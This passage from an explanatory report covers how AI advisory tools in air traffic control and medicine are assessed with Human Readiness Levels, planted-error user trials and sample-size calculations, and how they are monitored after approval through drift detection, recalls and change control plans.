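| 2 | A concept or application | Guidelines for designing it around its users |
| 3 | Proof of concept for critical functions | Requirements for supporting the users |
| 4 | Laboratory tests of components | Models, simple mock-ups and tests of single tasks |
| 5 | Tests of components in relevant conditions | Prototype tests on realistic parts of the job, with more representative users |
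| 6 | Demonstration of a prototype in relevant conditions | Demonstration of a mature design in a high-fidelity simulator or the real setting |
| 7 | Demonstration of a prototype in the operational setting | Full tests there with representative users |
| 8 | Qualification of the finished system | Tests and approval of the finished system in real operations |
| 9 | Successful operation | Successful operation, with continued monitoring of people and system |

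A January 2021 draft of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's standard, *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), also rates the risk when human readiness falls behind technology readiness. Early in development, a gap of one level is a moderate risk, two is high and three is very high. Later, when the design is almost final, a gap of one level is a high risk. Human-factors work can safely run a level or two ahead at first, for instance when a team tests a mock-up screen before the software exists, but it cannot reach level 7 without working equipment.

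To move a system up a level, human-factors experts answer a set of questions for its current level and judge whether the evidence meets the exit criteria. From level 4 onwards, that evidence includes a test report. For the conflict adviser to reach level 6, fully representative controllers would have to use it in realistic traffic, including emergencies, while testers measured their performance objectively. Under the standard, the experts choose the test methods, so readers cannot infer *c*, the share of the tool's errors that users catch, from a rating alone.

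### The autonomous ferry

Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, applied the scale to a Norwegian research case involving an autonomous passenger ferry with a control room on shore. The ferry was at technology level 4 to 5. The project had done a lot of human-factors work but had not documented it systematically, and it only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2. Under the draft standard, a gap this wide between technology and human readiness is a very high risk.

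The researchers then filled the gaps at levels 1 and 2. For level 1, they described how an operator's job changes from steering a ship to supervising one remotely. For level 2, they wrote guidelines on alarms and on what the remote operator needs to know. They also listed likely human errors and chose measures such as situation awareness, workload and reliance on the automation. Level 3 would come next, with a systematic search for hazards.

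Even after this repair, the ferry was two or three levels behind its technology. The case shows that the scale can expose a gap while there is still time to close it, but not that the ferry became safer. The rating was also low partly because some work had been done but not recorded.

### Who requires the scale, and what it lacks for AI

No regulator appears to require the scale. The US Department of Defense, which is a buyer of equipment, adopted it in August 2025, but the announcement from its research and engineering office, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), does not require its programmes to use it. The FAA paid for a study of how the scale could fit its purchasing of air traffic systems. That study, *Systematic Approach to Assessing the Readiness of a Technology* (Austrian, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023), found only 14 case studies of the scale, all retrospective,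 and no organisation that had applied it to a large purchase from the start.

A regulator can still require evidence of readiness without using a readiness scale. *Implications of Human Reliability Analysis for Human Readiness Levels* points out that a nuclear regulator cannot license an advanced reactor until it has enough assurance that operators can run the reactor, so a company risks a long delay if it neglects the work needed to show this.

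The most detailed criticism of the Human Readiness Levels comes from two supporters, Yalim and Handley (2025), the second of whom helped write the standard. In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, they propose separate technical and human criteria for AI at every level. They warn that a model's behaviour can drift between assessments, that nobody has defined how large an update must be to require a new assessment, and that goals such as "appropriate interpretability" have no standard measure. Generative AI fits the scale especially badly because its output is unpredictable. They also acknowledge that there is no robust evidence yet that using the scale reduces errors or saves money.

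### From silent running to wide use

The scale tracks progress, but somebody still has to design the tests. A cautious programme for an AI adviser would have four stages.

The first stage is silent running, in which the tool works on live data but operators cannot see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) describes how hospitals can use this stage to measure performance on their own patients and choose alert thresholds. Silent running also exposes practical faults, such as data that arrive late and more alerts than staff could handle.

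Silent running can estimate *e*, the tool's error rate, in real conditions. It cannot estimate *c*, because nobody is shown the advice to accept or reject. Some errors are also hard to identify. If the conflict adviser predicts that two aircraft will pass 3 miles apart and the controller turns one of them, nobody can observe how close they would have come. Hospitals have no agreed method for this stage. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found that researchers run silent trials in very different ways and use different measures of success.

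The next step is human-in-the-loop trials, in which real operators use the tool on realistic tasks. The testers plant errors in some of the advice, such as a turn into the path of a third aircraft. In other runs they create abnormal conditions, such as a frozen radar feed or a sudden loss of the tool in heavy traffic. They measure how many errors the controllers catch, how quickly they catch them, and how often they reject good advice. SAGAT questions can check whether the controllers still know the traffic, and a group without the tool provides a comparison. Nuclear companies already test whole control rooms in a similar way.

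This is the earliest stage that can measure *c*. But a few days in a simulator cannot reproduce the effect of a year of good advice on controllers, who also know that no real aircraft are at risk.

The next stage is limited use, for example in two airspace sectors on quiet shifts, with extra staff watching and fixed rules for switching the tool off. This shows how people behave in real work, including any shortcuts they invent. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends advance review of such plans by bodies like those that approve research on human subjects. Limited use is too small in scale to reveal very rare failures, and the first users may be keener and more careful than later ones. A medical tool may also need a randomised trial at this stage if its makers claim it helps patients.

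Wider use can reveal rare failures, differences between sites and slow effects such as loss of skill. It is much harder to tell what caused a change, because staffing, traffic and patients change too. If sites start using the system in random order, those still waiting can serve as a comparison.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that controllers miss fewer than 5 per cent of the tool's errors. If they really missed 5 per cent, they would catch each error with probability 0.95, and they would catch all of *n* independent errors with probability 0.95ⁿ. The testers need enough errors to make such a lucky run unlikely:

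0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

Fifty-nine trials without a miss therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that controllers miss fewer than 5 per cent. For any limit *m*, the number of trials is

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − *m*), or roughly 3 ÷ *m*.

| Limit on missed errors | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

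Testing against a 1 per cent limit on missed errors takes about 300 trials, because a short run without a miss is weak evidence when misses are that rare. Controllers who miss 1 per cent of errors would still have a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a miss.

One miss in 59 trials is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7.8 per cent, so the test no longer shows that the rate is below 5 per cent. The testers cannot then add 34 more trials to reach 93, because that would give a poor team a second chance to pass. Under that policy, controllers with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. The testers have to fix the number of trials and the permitted misses in advance.

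Good teams will also often fail the 59-trial test. Controllers who miss only 2 per cent of errors are well within the limit, but they have a 30 per cent chance of finishing the test without a miss. A larger test that allows a few misses takes more work but is fairer to them.

All these numbers assume that trials are independent, but repeated tests of the same people are not. Suppose one controller in ten never checks the advice and the other nine catch every error, so the true miss rate is 10 per cent. If six randomly chosen controllers face ten errors each, there is a 53 per cent chance that all six check the advice and the group catches all 60 errors. If 59 different controllers face one error each, the chance that they catch every error is about 0.2 per cent.

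### Why real errors may be harder to catch

The calculation covers the errors in the test, which operators may catch more easily than the tool's natural errors, partly because test errors occur more often. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a controller receives 40 a shift, 59 natural errors would take about 1,475 shifts to appear. No simulator study can last that long, so testers have to plant errors far more often, and a controller who has caught two in an hour will be watching for more.

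Testers can also plant only the errors they have thought of, and they need cases with a clear right answer to score. The tool's own errors may be subtler, and they may come from bad data that also feeds the controller's other displays, leaving the controller with nothing independent to check the advice against.

Silent running partly solves this problem, because engineers can save the tool's real mistakes and replay them in the simulator, except for those nobody noticed. Testers can also include long sessions with no errors and avoid telling participants what the study is about. A test could also be too hard if testers choose only the most deceptive cases. The result is most useful when testers report *c* separately for each kind of error.

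### Monitoring after approval

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes how a model that nobody has altered gradually becomes less accurate because patients, clinical practice and measurement change. This process is known as drift.

Drift in a fairly accurate tool takes time to detect. Suppose the conflict adviser's error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. In 1,000 recommendations, engineers would expect 20 errors instead of 10. If they investigate whenever a batch of 1,000 contains 17 or more errors, they will notice the doubling in about 78 per cent of batches. When the error rate hasn't changed, they will raise a false alarm in about 3 per cent. A busy centre could collect 1,000 recommendations in days, but a small hospital might need a year. Both also need a way to find out which recommendations were wrong.

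Software can quickly flag unusual input data and record how often users reject advice. But if the rejection rate falls, the tool may have improved or the users may have stopped checking. Regular simulator sessions with planted errors can show which has happened.

Incident reports are useful for sudden failures but not for slow ones. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline because such decline is not a reportable event. Recalls do pick up some wrong output. The American Hospital Association describes a study of 950 AI devices in which diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause of recalls.

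Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) examined recalls of 903 AI devices and found that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The estimated recall rate for devices with reports of incorrect use was 3.3 times the rate for other devices, although the data are also compatible with no difference. Such reports deserve attention because they involve both the device and the people using it.

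*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership and feedback channels but few studies of how healthcare organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in practice.

### Changes agreed in advance

Manufacturers also change their products deliberately. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets the maker of a medical device agree certain updates with the FDA in advance and then make them without a new application. The plan describes the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that the plan is not blanket permission for a model to keep learning by itself or for the maker to market it for a new purpose.

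Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, shows how a plan works. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers kept the test patients separate from the training patients and checked that the new version performed no worse than the old one in any subgroup. These tests of the model are sensible, but they don't show whether doctors who had learned the old version's weaknesses can recognise the new one's.

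Few manufacturers use such plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. As Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan. The public information about those 43 was often incomplete:

| Part of the plan | Share of plans that reported it |
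|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Method for making and testing them | 83% |
| How users will be told | 74% |
| Assessment of the effects | 72% |
| All four parts | 72% |

Of the plans that explained how users would hear about a change, 70 per cent relied on new labels or instructions and only 33 per cent on a notice in the software. A radiologist may never reread the instructions and so may not know that the tool now makes different mistakes.

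The share of devices with a plan depends on which devices researchers count. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7 per cent). This share is low, but some manufacturers may not intend to change their models. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified.

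The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

A reasonable rule for any advisory tool would be to rerun a library of recorded cases after every update, and to repeat the trial with users when the update changes the display or the kinds of error the tool makes.

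### The cost of testing and the cost of delay

Testing takes money and time, and randomised trials take the most. Yalim and Handley warn that a full programme may be impractical for small organisations. If the tool works, delaying it can also lead to deaths. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, makes this argument about updates, which can reach patients late if each needs its own review.

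A hypothetical sepsis tool has an 80 per cent chance of saving 100 lives a year across a group of hospitals, and a 20 per cent chance of causing 200 extra deaths a year because staff relax and miss cases. A one-year test would show which is true, and hospitals would then keep the tool only if it helped.

| Policy | Expected lives saved over three years |
|---|---|
| Use everywhere at once; nobody ever notices any harm | 120 |
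| Test for a year before any use | 160 |
| Use in a random half of the hospitals for a year, then decide | 180 |
| Use everywhere at once; any harm becomes obvious after a year | 200 |

Immediate use is the best option if staff would soon notice from ordinary experience that a tool was harmful, and the worst if they would not. For sepsis, they probably would not, because a death after a missed case looks like many other deaths from infection. Hospitals had used Epic's first model for years before outsiders published a test of it. Starting in half of the hospitals provides some of the benefit during the test and still allows a comparison with the other half.

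Some tools don't need the whole test programme. A program that suggests a slightly more efficient cruising altitude can do little damage, so silent running and a short user trial may be enough. Testing with planted errors is most justified where one uncaught mistake can kill, and it often takes only a modest amount of staff time there. For example, a trial in which 59 controllers each spend half a day in a simulator takes about 30 working days in total.
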